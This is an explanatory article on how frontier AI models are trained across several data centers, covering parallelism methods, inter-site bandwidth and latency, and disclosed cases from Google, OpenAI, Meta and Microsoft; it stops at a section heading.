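# Frontier AI training runs reported to span several data centers, and the networks between the sites

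## How one training run can be split between data centers

A large language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer adjusts them in many small steps until the model predicts text well. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of AI chips running for months, and developers have usually put all the chips in one place. A cluster is a group of chips joined by one fast network, and it may fill part of a building, a whole building or several buildings. A site, or campus, is one location with one or more data center buildings, usually within about a kilometer of each other. A region is several sites within roughly 100 km of each other.

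In a multi-site run, chips at two or more sites train a single model together. Google's Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are the best-known cases. OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-4.5 was trained this way, according to *multicluster training*, a collection of online research notes. Microsoft has since built a network between Wisconsin and Atlanta for such runs.

### One training step

In data parallelism, the developer loads identical copies of the model onto separate groups of chips and gives each copy a different share of each batch of text. Each copy uses its share to compute a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The copies then average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce. Every copy uses that average to update its parameters, so all the copies are identical again when the next step begins.

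In this method, called synchronous training, no copy starts the next step until the average has arrived. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that every frontier model up to then, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok, was trained synchronously. The method is stable because the copies never drift apart, but they all have to wait for the slowest participant. A single chip that runs 10% slow makes the entire run 10% slower, and a slow link between two sites also holds up the whole run.

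### What has to stay inside a cluster

One copy of a large model does not fit on one chip. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a model with 535 billion parameters. In a common training setup, each parameter takes up 16 bytes, because the chips must hold its gradient and the optimizer's running records as well as the parameter itself. The total is almost 8 TiB. An NVIDIA B200 chip has 185 GiB of memory, so a single copy needs at least 44 chips, even before the model processes any text. Splitting one copy over many chips is called model parallelism, and it takes several forms.

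Tensor parallelism divides each matrix multiplication among chips, so the chips must combine partial results inside every layer. Context parallelism divides a long text among chips. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, and data has to travel to them and back. All three methods exchange data far more often than once per training step. Pipeline parallelism is less demanding. It assigns successive layers to different chips, and each chip passes its intermediate results to the next.

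*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta splits training runs between buildings in production. Meta has run training jobs on about 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since it trained Llama 4. It confines tensor, context and expert parallelism to a zone within one building, lets pipeline parallelism cross between zones, and uses data parallelism between buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic leaves a building. The distances were short, though. Of the packets that crossed between buildings, 99% arrived within 85 microseconds, and light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so they traveled at most about 17 km.

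Pipeline parallelism can be faster than data parallelism over the long link. Li and colleagues compared the two on a link with only a sixteenth of the capacity the chips could have used. Data parallelism was 28% faster for a conventional model of 17 billion parameters, but pipeline parallelism was 49% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts. The difference arises because data parallelism sends gradients, which have an entry for every parameter of every expert and so grow as the developer adds experts, while pipeline parallelism sends the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, which stay the same size. The experiments were small, with 128 GPUs in the mixture-of-experts case, but many current models are of that type, so the usual rule that only data parallelism crosses between sites is a little too simple.

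### Why developers accept the trouble

Developers split training runs between data centers mainly because a single site can't get enough electricity. Epoch AI's 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* planned for a 10 GW training run, but found only about 800 MW of spare capacity at the best single location among American gas power plants. Requests to connect loads above 200 MW to the grid took more than 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build transmission lines for one very large customer that might leave. According to NVIDIA, a single facility can also run out of cooling and floor space. A developer may also own or rent chips in several places, none of which has enough for the whole run.

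But splitting a run between sites adds long links that can fail, and it makes the software for scheduling and fault recovery harder to write. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, and to use networks of sites mainly for runs above 10 GW.

### Bandwidth and round-trip time

Bandwidth and round-trip time both limit how well a link can serve a training run. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second, given here in terabits per second (Tb/s) or petabits per second (Pb/s), where 1 Pb/s is 1,000 Tb/s. Round-trip time is how long a signal takes to reach the other site and return. A developer can add bandwidth by lighting more fiber, but this does not shorten the round-trip time.

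A simple formula gives the time that bandwidth alone imposes on one exchange:

exchange time = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bandwidth

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers in different places, gives the example of a model with 1 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, its gradient is 2 GB. That is 16 gigabits, at 8 bits per byte, so sending it at 1 Gb/s takes at least 16 seconds.

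The result is a minimum because the formula counts only one copy of the gradient going one way. In an all-reduce, each site has to contribute its own gradient and receive the average. Epoch AI's design joins 23 sites in a ring, and each link carries 22/23 of a full gradient in each direction, or nearly two copies in all. Fiber links can carry traffic both ways at once, so the time is still close to the formula's result if the quoted bandwidth is available in each direction. Meta's version of data parallelism also divides the stored parameters among the chips, so data crosses between buildings twice in every step, once to collect parameters and once to combine gradients. Li and colleagues also found that all-reduce operations used a long link less efficiently than plain transfers from one chip to another.

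Overlapping communication with computation reduces the delay from exchanging gradients. The chips compute the gradient from the model's last layer back to its first, so they can start sending the last layer's part while they are still calculating the rest. If an exchange takes place entirely during computation, it adds almost no time to the training run, even when it lasts for seconds.

In September 2024 Patel and colleagues considered about 5 Pb/s a reasonable assumption for near-future bandwidth between sites in the same region, and 1 Pb/s reasonable between regions. Nobody had built these networks, and the model they considered was also hypothetical, with 100 trillion parameters or more. At 4 bytes each, 100 trillion parameters make 400 TB, or 3.2 petabits, which takes 0.64 seconds to send at 5 Pb/s. Patel and colleagues concluded from this that exchanges between sites would not be a major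 bottleneck. Between regions, at 1 Pb/s, the same exchange would take 3.2 seconds.

Epoch AI estimated how much bandwidth a hypothetical 10 GW run would need to train a model of 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Beyond a certain batch size, more text per step hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research to put that size at about 1.1 billion tokens. The run then needs about 1.8 million steps, and to finish in 100 days each step can last no more than about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed 5% of a five-second step, or 250 milliseconds, for exchanging gradients between sites, on the pessimistic assumption that the exchange does not overlap with computation. The gradient, at 2 bytes per parameter, comes to about 1.15 petabits. Sending it at 6 Pb/s takes about 190 milliseconds, and the signal takes another 24 milliseconds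 to travel through 4,800 km of fiber.

Epoch AI's design requires 6 Pb/s over thousands of kilometers, slightly more than Patel and colleagues expected within a single region and six times the 1 Pb/s they expected between regions. At 1 Pb/s, the same exchange would take nearly 1.2 seconds, or about a quarter of the training step if none of it overlapped with computation. The design's bandwidth is thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI nonetheless estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers, because most of the money goes into digging the trench and extra fibers add little to the cost.

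Both calculations are for models far larger than any whose size is public. The largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 2 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, its gradient would be 32 terabits, which a 128 Tb/s connection could send in a quarter of a second.

The two analyses disagree mainly about how much round-trip time matters. Patel and colleagues calculated 43.2 milliseconds from the American east coast to the west coast and back, not counting delay in the equipment, and considered that hard to overcome for standard synchronous training. They expected this delay, rather than bandwidth, to be the lasting constraint. Epoch AI regarded a delay of 24 milliseconds as minor. The effect depends largely on how many times per step the sites have to wait for each other. One wait of 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of a five-second step. But in a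 simulation by Li and colleagues, a link delay of one millisecond slowed training badly. The simulated job made 62 separate exchanges per step, each of which passed small pieces of data around a ring of 1,024 GPUs.

Small messages also leave much of a long link's capacity unused. Li and colleagues note that if a chip sends one message at a time, its transfer rate cannot exceed the message size divided by the delay. Over 500 km, where the one-way delay is about 2.5 milliseconds, 8 MB messages move at no more than 3.2 GB per second, however much the fiber can carry. Software for multi-site runs is therefore designed to send fewer, larger messages.

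### Synchronizing in layers, and less often

In NVIDIA's hierarchical method, the chips at each site first add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one slice of the model. Each slice's total then crosses the long link once to be combined with the matching total from the other site, and the chips within each site share the results. The run remains synchronous, and the averaged gradients are unchanged.

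NVIDIA tested the method in 2025 on Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. It first measured training on 3,072 GPUs in one Chicago data center, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The measured network round trip between the sites was 21 milliseconds. The two-site run kept more than 96% of the single-site speed, and the GPUs did useful calculation at 49% of their theoretical peak, compared with 51% at one site.

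That is good evidence that a round trip of 21 milliseconds is no obstacle in itself. It is weaker evidence about frontier runs, because NVIDIA did not disclose the link's bandwidth and 3,072 GPUs is about a thirtieth of the number in Meta's jobs. Spreading the same batch over more chips shortens each step, which leaves less computation time to overlap with the exchange.

Patel and colleagues use "hierarchical" for a more extensive scheme, in which buildings on one campus synchronize often, sites within a region less often, and distant regions least often. Sites can differ in size. If one has 100,000 GPUs and another 75,000, the smaller site takes a batch about three-quarters as large, and its result gets less weight in the average. Between exchanges, each site updates its own copy of the model, so the copies temporarily drift apart.

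Synchronizing less often can greatly reduce communication between sites. Prime Intellect describes a Google DeepMind approach in which the sites synchronize only once every 500 steps, so the 16-second exchange in its example adds an average of about 0.03 seconds per step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the bandwidth that two data centers need to keep their chips busy 95% of the time when training a model of 5 billion parameters with one-second steps. Ordinary data parallelism needs 198 Gb/s. Infrequent synchronization needs 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s if the exchanged numbers are also compressed to 4 bits each. With five-second steps, ordinary data parallelism needs only 40 Gb/s.

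Core Automation, which the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded in 2026, according to Axios (2026), trained a mixture-of-experts model of about 32 billion parameters on clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart. Its November 2026 write-up, *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands*, describes the run. The clusters were connected at 25 Gb/s, much less bandwidth than most developers would consider. At 2 bytes per parameter, one full exchange over that link takes about 20 seconds, while the round trip through that much fiber takes only about 0.15 seconds. If the sites exchanged full gradients after every five-second step, the chips would be idle most of the time. With one exchange per 100 such steps, the exchanges would add about 4% to the length of the run.

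Training Nemotron-4 340B over that link would not have been feasible with an exchange at every step. Its gradient is more than ten times as large, and sending it within five seconds takes about 1.1 Tb/s, over forty times the bandwidth Core Automation had. Whether two sites can train one model together therefore depends on the size of the model, the length of a step and the number of steps between exchanges, as well as the bandwidth between the sites.

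Infrequent synchronization changes the training itself, and speed measurements do not capture the harm this can do. Copies of the model that have drifted apart may not average into a good one, and Patel and colleagues expected that developers would need considerable engineering work to prevent this. Meta has so far avoided the risk. Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the results of training unchanged, to avoid complicating the work of the researchers who tune and debug the models.

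## Google's Gemini models

Like Meta, Google still used synchronous training when it split one of its largest runs between data centers. The run trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the first Gemini family, which Google launched in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's technical report on the family, gives the main facts, and a Google executive added a few more in an interview.

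### How Google trained Gemini Ultra

The team trained Ultra on a "large fleet" of TPUv4 chips in multiple data centers. TPUs (Tensor Processing Units) are AI chips that Google designs. Google installs v4 chips in SuperPods, units of 4,096 chips connected by a dedicated fast network. It used model parallelism within each SuperPod and data parallelism across SuperPods. Google's own networks connected the SuperPods in different data centers, and the team described the networks' latency and bandwidth as sufficient for synchronous training. The copies of the model therefore exchanged gradients at every step, partly over links between data centers.

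*Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a literature review, describes two earlier models that Google trained on more than one pod. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, ran on two TPUv4 pods with 3,072 chips each, and each pod processed different data. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, used pipeline parallelism across four pods. Google later took PaLM's approach with Ultra, but put the SuperPods in separate data centers.

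A single Python program controlled the whole Ultra run. Google's compiler, which turns the model's code into instructions for the chips, scheduled the exchanges in advance so that they overlapped with computation as much as possible. The Gemini Team reported, without giving figures, that the time per step varied very little, which suggests that the long links did not cause frequent stalls.

### Inside a SuperPod

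*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google builds these machines. The basic unit is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, which fits in one rack with 16 host computers, one for every four chips. Electrical cables connect the chips within a cube, and each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links. Matching links from opposite faces go to the same optical switch, so the 96 links connect the cube to 48 switches, each of which connects to all 64 cubes. Mirrors inside each switch steer light from one fiber to another. Google can move the mirrors to join any set of cubes into a larger grid, wherever the racks stand.

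Google uses the optical switches largely to work around failed hardware. A SuperPod has 1,024 host computers, and Jouppi and colleagues designed for each to be unavailable between 0.1% and 1% of the time. If failures are independent, all 1,024 hosts work simultaneously only about 36% of the time at 0.1% unavailability, and less than 1% of the time at 0.5%. At the higher rate, a job that needed every chip in a machine with fixed wiring would hardly ever run. The switches let Google leave out a cube with a faulty host and connect a spare. About one of the 64 cubes has a faulty host at any moment at 0.1% unavailability, and about five do at 0.5%.

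When training Ultra, Google held back a small number of cubes in each SuperPod as spares and for maintenance, so each SuperPod contributed somewhat fewer than 4,096 chips. Google did not say how many cubes it held back. The system could rearrange the cubes in about 10 seconds.

Google also changed how a run recovers from a failure. Developers usually save the model to storage at intervals, and after a failure they reload the last saved version and repeat the lost steps. In data parallelism, an intact copy of the model can replace a lost one directly, so the Gemini Team kept redundant copies in memory. It credited faster recovery with raising the "goodput" of its largest training job from 85% to 97%. It defined goodput as the share of the job's total time spent computing useful new steps.

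The 97% goodput figure counts time spent on useful new steps, so it does not show how well the network performed. A slow link could make every step 10% longer without lowering goodput, because the steps would still be useful and new. NVIDIA's figure of more than 96% for its run between Chicago and Ashburn compares two-site speed with single-site speed. Google has published no such comparison for Ultra.

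### What Thomas Kurian added

The technical report alone is compatible with a run at a single site, since several data centers can share a campus. Shortly after the launch, Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told DCD, a data center trade publication, that Ultra "was trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites." His statement is the best evidence that Ultra was a multi-site run in the sense used here. DCD described PaLM 2, Google's previous flagship model, as trained at a single facility.

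Kurian said that distributing training let Google assemble a larger cluster than the space and power at one location would allow, and that it added resilience, for example if one location has trouble with its power supply. The larger cluster is the usual motive for multi-site runs. In synchronous training, a site that loses power holds up all the others, but the others still have complete copies of the model, so the run can resume once the software has removed the lost site. Google has not said whether this happened during Ultra's training.

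Kurian declined to say how many locations Google used. Google has not disclosed where they were, how far apart they were, the bandwidth between them or the number of chips in the run. Since the run combined SuperPods in multiple data centers, it must have used at least two SuperPods, which together hold 8,192 chips including spares, but the number of chips may have been much higher. Google also published parameter counts only for Nano, the smallest size of Gemini, and not for Ultra. Outsiders cannot calculate how long Ultra's gradient exchanges took without the parameter count and the bandwidth, or tell how much delay Google's method tolerated without the distance.

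### Where such a run could take place

The most detailed public account of Google's possible locations is an outside analysis, published by SemiAnalysis in September 2024. In it, Patel and colleagues identified two groups of Google data centers close enough together for this kind of training. The first has three sites about 15 miles (24 km) from each other, in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and in Omaha and Papillion, Nebraska, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Patel and colleagues estimated that Council Bluffs and Papillion together had more than 500 MW of capacity in 2023, much of it for TPUs, and expected the four sites to reach about a gigawatt by 2026. The second group has three sites around Columbus, Ohio, which they expected to reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025.

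They also described a Google program called MegaScaler, which divides a synchronous training job among pods on one campus and among campuses in the same region. Within a region, delays are short. Light takes about 0.8 milliseconds to travel through 80 km of fiber and back, though cable routes are longer than the straight line between sites. NVIDIA's test run worked with a round-trip time of 21 milliseconds.

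If Google used MegaScaler or something like it for Ultra, the sites were probably in one region, but this is an inference. Patel and colleagues wrote that Google trained Ultra in multiple data centers, but they did not say which. They reported many TPUs around Council Bluffs and TPUv4 chips at New Albany, near Columbus, which does not favor either group of sites. Microsoft's remark in 2025 that nobody had yet faced training across regions is also consistent with a run within one region, but it is not evidence of where Google's sites were. Patel and colleagues considered 5 Pb/s reasonable within a region, but this was a projection for the near future, so it can't be used as the unreported bandwidth between Ultra's sites.

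### Gemini 2.5

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports synchronous data-parallel training over multiple pods of Google's newer TPUv5p chips in multiple data centers. Each pod had 8,960 chips, more than twice as many as a SuperPod. Google again left out the number of pods, the locations, the distances and the bandwidth. There is no statement like Kurian's for this model family, so the data centers may have been on one campus or several.

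The report contains much more about failures than about the network. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Previously, each interruption could last 10 minutes or more while the system waited for healthy machines. For Gemini 2.5, the system dropped the affected group of chips, called a slice, and continued with the rest at about 97% of normal throughput until the slice recovered. The switch took tens of seconds. At three interruptions an hour, 10-minute waits would use up half the run, and 30-second waits 2.5%.

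The team also had to handle silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without any sign of an error. In data parallelism, a corrupted gradient enters the average and then every copy of the model, at every site. The Gemini Team had expected such an event to affect Ultra's training every week or two. For Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault.

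The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or steps that the team undid while debugging the model. If all steps took equally long, useful new steps filled about 89% of the time. That is lower than Ultra's 97%, although Google may not have counted everything the same way in both reports. The team attributed the lost time to reconfiguring after failures and to rare cases in which the reconfiguration itself failed, so the lower figure does not indicate that the links between data centers had become a problem.

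### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google has published less about the training of later models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the hardware (TPUs) and software (JAX and Pathways), but not the number or location of the data centers. Google used the same software for Ultra, but the software runs on one campus or several, so its use doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was trained across several sites. The omission is not evidence of a return to single-site training either, because the card is a short summary that also leaves out the TPU generation and the number of chips.

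Gemini 2.5 is the latest generation for which Google is known to have described training across several data centers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the main safety document for Gemini 4, is mostly about misuse and loss of control.

### The Virgo network

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes three layers of Google's network. The first connects the chips within a pod, and the second, Virgo, connects pods with each other. The third, Jupiter, connects the chips to storage and ordinary computers, and Google also uses it to extend very large training runs across multiple sites. This is Google's most direct recent statement that it trains models at more than one site, but Siman-Tov and Singh did not name a model, give a date, or state the distance or bandwidth between sites.

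Virgo can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips, with a stated bandwidth of up to 47 Pb/s between one half of the network and the other. This is the capacity within a single Virgo network, so it is not comparable to the 5 Pb/s that Patel and colleagues projected for links between sites.

A month later, Koley and Singh (2026) added in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that Virgo can expand across multiple data centers. Together with the first post, this suggests that Virgo can join neighboring buildings, while Jupiter and Google's long-distance network join campuses. Koley and Singh also wrote that Google's software allows up to a million TPU 8t chips to work as one cluster with almost no loss of efficiency. That many chips would take at least eight Virgo networks of 134,000 chips each. They did not say whether Google had built such a cluster, or whether its chips would be at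 one site.

Koley and Singh described Google as distributing "AI workloads" across campuses to get around each campus's power limits. That phrase could include answering users' requests as well as training, and different campuses can answer requests independently. Their post also describes connections that grow in steps of 3.2 Tb/s to petabit-per-second capacity, but these are part of a service for customers who need to bring training data to Google's chips from elsewhere, and the figures are not the bandwidth for exchanging gradients. Google Cloud has said that the infrastructure it sells, which now includes Virgo, also powers the Gemini models. But it announced Virgo as an addition in April 2026, and in that statement it did not link the new network to the training of any particular Gemini model.

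### Training over longer distances

Google is also working on training across regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a method in which sites synchronize infrequently. In one test, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gb/s, and it matched the quality of a model trained in one data center. At 2 bytes per parameter, exchanging the full gradient once over such links would take 38 to 96 seconds, so synchronizing at every step would have been impractical.

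The model was very small by frontier standards. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, treated the method as research into using idle chips across Google's data centers. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, Douillard (2026) wrote that frontier training has traditionally relied on tightly connected, closely synchronized chips, and that this approach still works very well for today's best models. He presented the new method as preparation for future generations of models, when keeping so many chips synchronized will be harder.

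## OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and later models trained at one site

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, on February 27, 2025. The evidence that it was trained at several sites is weaker than the evidence for Gemini Ultra, though people often mention the two together. Thomas Kurian said that Google trained Ultra at multiple sites, while OpenAI's clearest statement is about multiple clusters, which can share one campus.

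### What OpenAI said about GPT-4.5

In April 2025 OpenAI published a recorded conversation about the run. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said that the team needed more compute than before and that it "was not available as part of one cluster." He added, "We had to go to multicluster training." He had helped to build the system, so there is little reason to doubt that the run used more than one cluster. He did not say where the clusters were.

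Tootoonchian also said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software as GPT-4, and that its approach to "state management" had changed, though he did not explain how. The state of a training run is everything the software must keep consistent from one step to the next, such as the parameters, the optimizer's records and the position in the training data. Keeping it consistent is harder when the chips belong to several clusters.

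The speakers talked at more length about failures. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which summarizes and quotes the conversation, describes high failure rates early in the run, when the hardware was new and the team did not yet understand its faults. The rates later dropped significantly. The team started the run with known problems and fixed them along the way. A bug in a simple summation function in the PyTorch software library caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, and fixing it cleared up several problems that had looked unrelated.

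Tootoonchian also wanted the network to work around its own faults and keep supplying bandwidth, so that the training software would not have to deal with them. He said GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what OpenAI could keep up with on its existing software, and that he most wanted fault tolerance for a run ten times larger.

The speakers also discussed whether anyone would ever train a model synchronously on 10 million GPUs. One expected such a run to be "semi-synchronous", and another thought that not all parts of the system would communicate with each other. They were talking about future runs, which suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in the ordinary synchronous way. This is only an inference, because OpenAI has not described how the clusters exchanged gradients.

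OpenAI's other statements are less informative. At least one viewer thought the February 2025 launch video hinted at compute in more than one location. In *Introducing GPT-4.5*, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", but didn't name any sites. The plural could mean that one run spanned several clusters, or that the main run used one supercomputer and later stages of training used another. The training section of the system card that OpenAI (2025) published with the model covers data sources, filtering and fine-tuning methods, but not chips, clusters or sites.

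### Whether the clusters were at different sites

Two neighboring buildings with separate fast networks are two clusters, even if only a few hundred meters of fiber connect them. Companies also use the word differently, and another company might have counted five clusters where Meta counted one. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, Meta emptied five adjacent data centers, dug new fiber trenches and quadrupled the network capacity to create what it called one cluster, with 129,000 H100 GPUs.

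Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power at the time, had two main training locations for OpenAI before 2026, according to *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, a SemiAnalysis report by Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025). The first, in Iowa, had about 25,000 A100 chips in two halls of a single building, and OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 there. At the second, in Arizona, Microsoft completed a building with H100 chips in 2023, a separate one with H200 chips in 2024, and two with GB200 chips in 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that the four buildings had about 130,000 GPUs in total.

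The two GB200 buildings almost certainly came too late for the GPT-4.5 run, because a run of this size takes months and OpenAI released the model in February 2025. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in Arizona, it probably used the H100 and H200 buildings. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and more memory, so the two would work well together in a synchronous run. "Multicluster" could then mean just two buildings in the same area, each with its own network.

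In *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that began when the model came out, a commenter gave a different count, passing on a claim that the Arizona site, in Goodyear, had 100,000 H100s in three buildings. The commenter estimated from this that GPT-4.5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do in three months. Because the estimate is based on the size of the Goodyear site, it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained the model there.

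Other known sites are unlikely to have shared the run with Arizona. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, began operating in September 2025, according to Ontiveros and colleagues, and the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, a later OpenAI training location, was not yet running that November. The Iowa cluster was available, but its 25,000 A100 chips would have added little, because an A100 is only about a third as fast as an H100. But Microsoft was also paying the cloud companies CoreWeave and Oracle for extra capacity, some of which could have been used for the run.

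GPT-4.5 is confirmed to have trained on multiple clusters, which may have been at different sites. OpenAI has not disclosed the sites, the distance or bandwidth between the clusters, the number of chips, the method of synchronization or the number of parameters. As with Gemini Ultra, outsiders therefore cannot calculate how long the gradient exchanges took. OpenAI's launch price of $75 per million input tokens was thirty times its price for GPT-4o, which suggests a much larger model, but the price also reflects profit margins and demand.

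### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Texas

OpenAI has since described two newer models as trained at a single site. It wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, the flagship site of its Stargate data center program. The site runs on Oracle's cloud and uses NVIDIA GB200 systems. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which came from its largest training run up to then. That run used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Axios did not name the town, but it was probably Abilene.

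These disclosures show that the number of training sites does not simply rise with each larger model. They also fit the reason Tootoonchian gave for splitting GPT-4.5, because by 2026 OpenAI had a site with more than 100,000 newer GPUs, each more than twice as fast as an H100. Epoch AI had expected this preference for single campuses.

### How MRC connects 100,000 GPUs

The network, like power, limits the size of a cluster. It must connect all the GPUs, and each extra layer of switches adds cost, delay and parts that can fail. OpenAI and several partners, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, developed a network protocol called MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection) to deal with this. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A year earlier, Tootoonchian, a co-author of the paper, had asked for much of what MRC does.

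One of today's fastest switches can handle 51.2 Tb/s, enough for 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, the speed of each GPU's network card. A conventional three-layer network of these switches can connect at most 65,536 GPUs. OpenAI instead splits each card's connection into eight 100 Gb/s links and builds eight parallel networks, called planes. At 100 Gb/s, the same switch has 512 ports. Each lower-layer switch uses 256 ports for network cards and 256 for upper-layer switches, and each upper-layer switch connects to 512 lower-layer switches. Two layers can therefore connect 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs.

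Data now passes through at most three switches, rather than five or seven in the conventional designs. The network needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network of the same capacity.

The drawback is that each connection is slower and easier to overload. Older protocols send a whole transfer along one path so that its packets arrive in order. MRC spreads a transfer's packets over hundreds of paths in all eight planes. Each packet carries its destination memory address, so the packets can arrive in any order. If a packet is lost, the sender stops using that path, resends the packet on another, and tests the old path in the background until it works again.

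Araujo and colleagues report how this worked in real training jobs. Operators had to restart four upper-layer switches during a job on 75,000 GPUs. For the one they show in detail, training slowed briefly when the switch failed, and the restart itself had no effect. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part repeatedly cut the connections of three computers. The job ran about 25% slower for a minute, then returned to full speed without crashing. OpenAI wrote in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) that before MRC, a failed link between a GPU's network card and its switch would have stopped the whole job.

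None of this is evidence of training between sites. Araujo and colleagues say in one sentence that they use an extended version of the addressing scheme to send data between clusters, but they do not give the distance between them or describe a training job that used it. As with GPT-4.5, the clusters could be next to each other. OpenAI has installed MRC in Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers and has used it to train several models, but it could have trained each one at a single site.

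Their measurements also come from much shorter connections. A small message between two GPUs took 6.54 microseconds to pass through both layers of switches, about as long as light takes to travel 1.3 km in fiber. The round trip in NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn took about 1,600 times as long as the round trip between these GPUs. MRC can bypass a failed path within tens of microseconds partly because the sender learns of a lost packet quickly. The sender would take milliseconds to learn of the loss over a distance like the one in NVIDIA's test.

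### Meta's Muse Wonder and the Prometheus cluster

Meta has also named one site for its recent frontier model, Muse Wonder. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) says that Meta trained it on the first phase of Prometheus, a very large cluster in New Albany, Ohio. Two years earlier, the site was an ordinary data center for web traffic.

Prometheus occupies many buildings, including traditional data centers, buildings designed for AI, and structures that Meta can put up quickly. Miles of fiber connect them, and Meta runs them as a single machine. In October 2026 Prometheus had hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta planned to expand it to about a million. Lee and colleagues did not say how many GPUs trained Muse Wonder.

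They reported that the chips spent more than 85% of the main training run on useful work, with about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job with 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted roughly every 28 minutes. A cluster at one site therefore has many of the same problems with failures that Google described for its runs in multiple data centers.

An earlier post, Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), gives bandwidth figures for the network layer that joins the buildings. The GPUs in one part of the cluster can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as their links to this layer can carry. Limiting the links' capacity this way is sensible if most of the traffic stays inside a building, as it does in Meta's production jobs.

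Meta also gave 16 to 48 Pb/s as an example of the capacity between two regions. This is at least three times the 5 Pb/s that Patel and colleagues considered reasonable within a region in 2024, and at least sixteen times what they expected between regions. At 16 Pb/s, the 32-terabit gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters would take 2 milliseconds to send.

Meta did not define "region" or say how far apart its regions are, and it described Prometheus as several buildings "in a single larger region". It also did not say that the links between regions had carried a training run. The figure shows that Meta is designing very large connections. This matches Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025), which said the company was working to extend AI clusters between multiple data centers. But the figure does not show that Muse Wonder was trained at more than one site, and the October post points to a single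 site.

### What "trained at" one site can leave out

A developer that names one site for a model's training may not be describing every stage. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which copies of the model attempt tasks and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. The copies can work independently, so they do not all need to be on one fast network. Ontiveros and colleagues noted that these later stages were using rapidly growing amounts of compute and did not need much of it in one place.

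Meta gave separate figures for Muse Wonder's pretraining and reinforcement learning, and said it trained the model at Prometheus. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.5 does not distinguish between stages, so the company may have done the pretraining in Abilene and some of the later work elsewhere. OpenAI also used other models to help supervise GPT-6 Astra's training, and those models could have run at a different site.

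## Microsoft's Fairwater network between Wisconsin and Atlanta

On November 12, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked a new AI campus near Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, and that the two could work on a single training job. GeekWire put the distance between them at roughly 700 miles (about 1,130 km). Microsoft did not describe a finished training run. Google and OpenAI had described finished runs, but without saying where the chips were.

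### The two campuses

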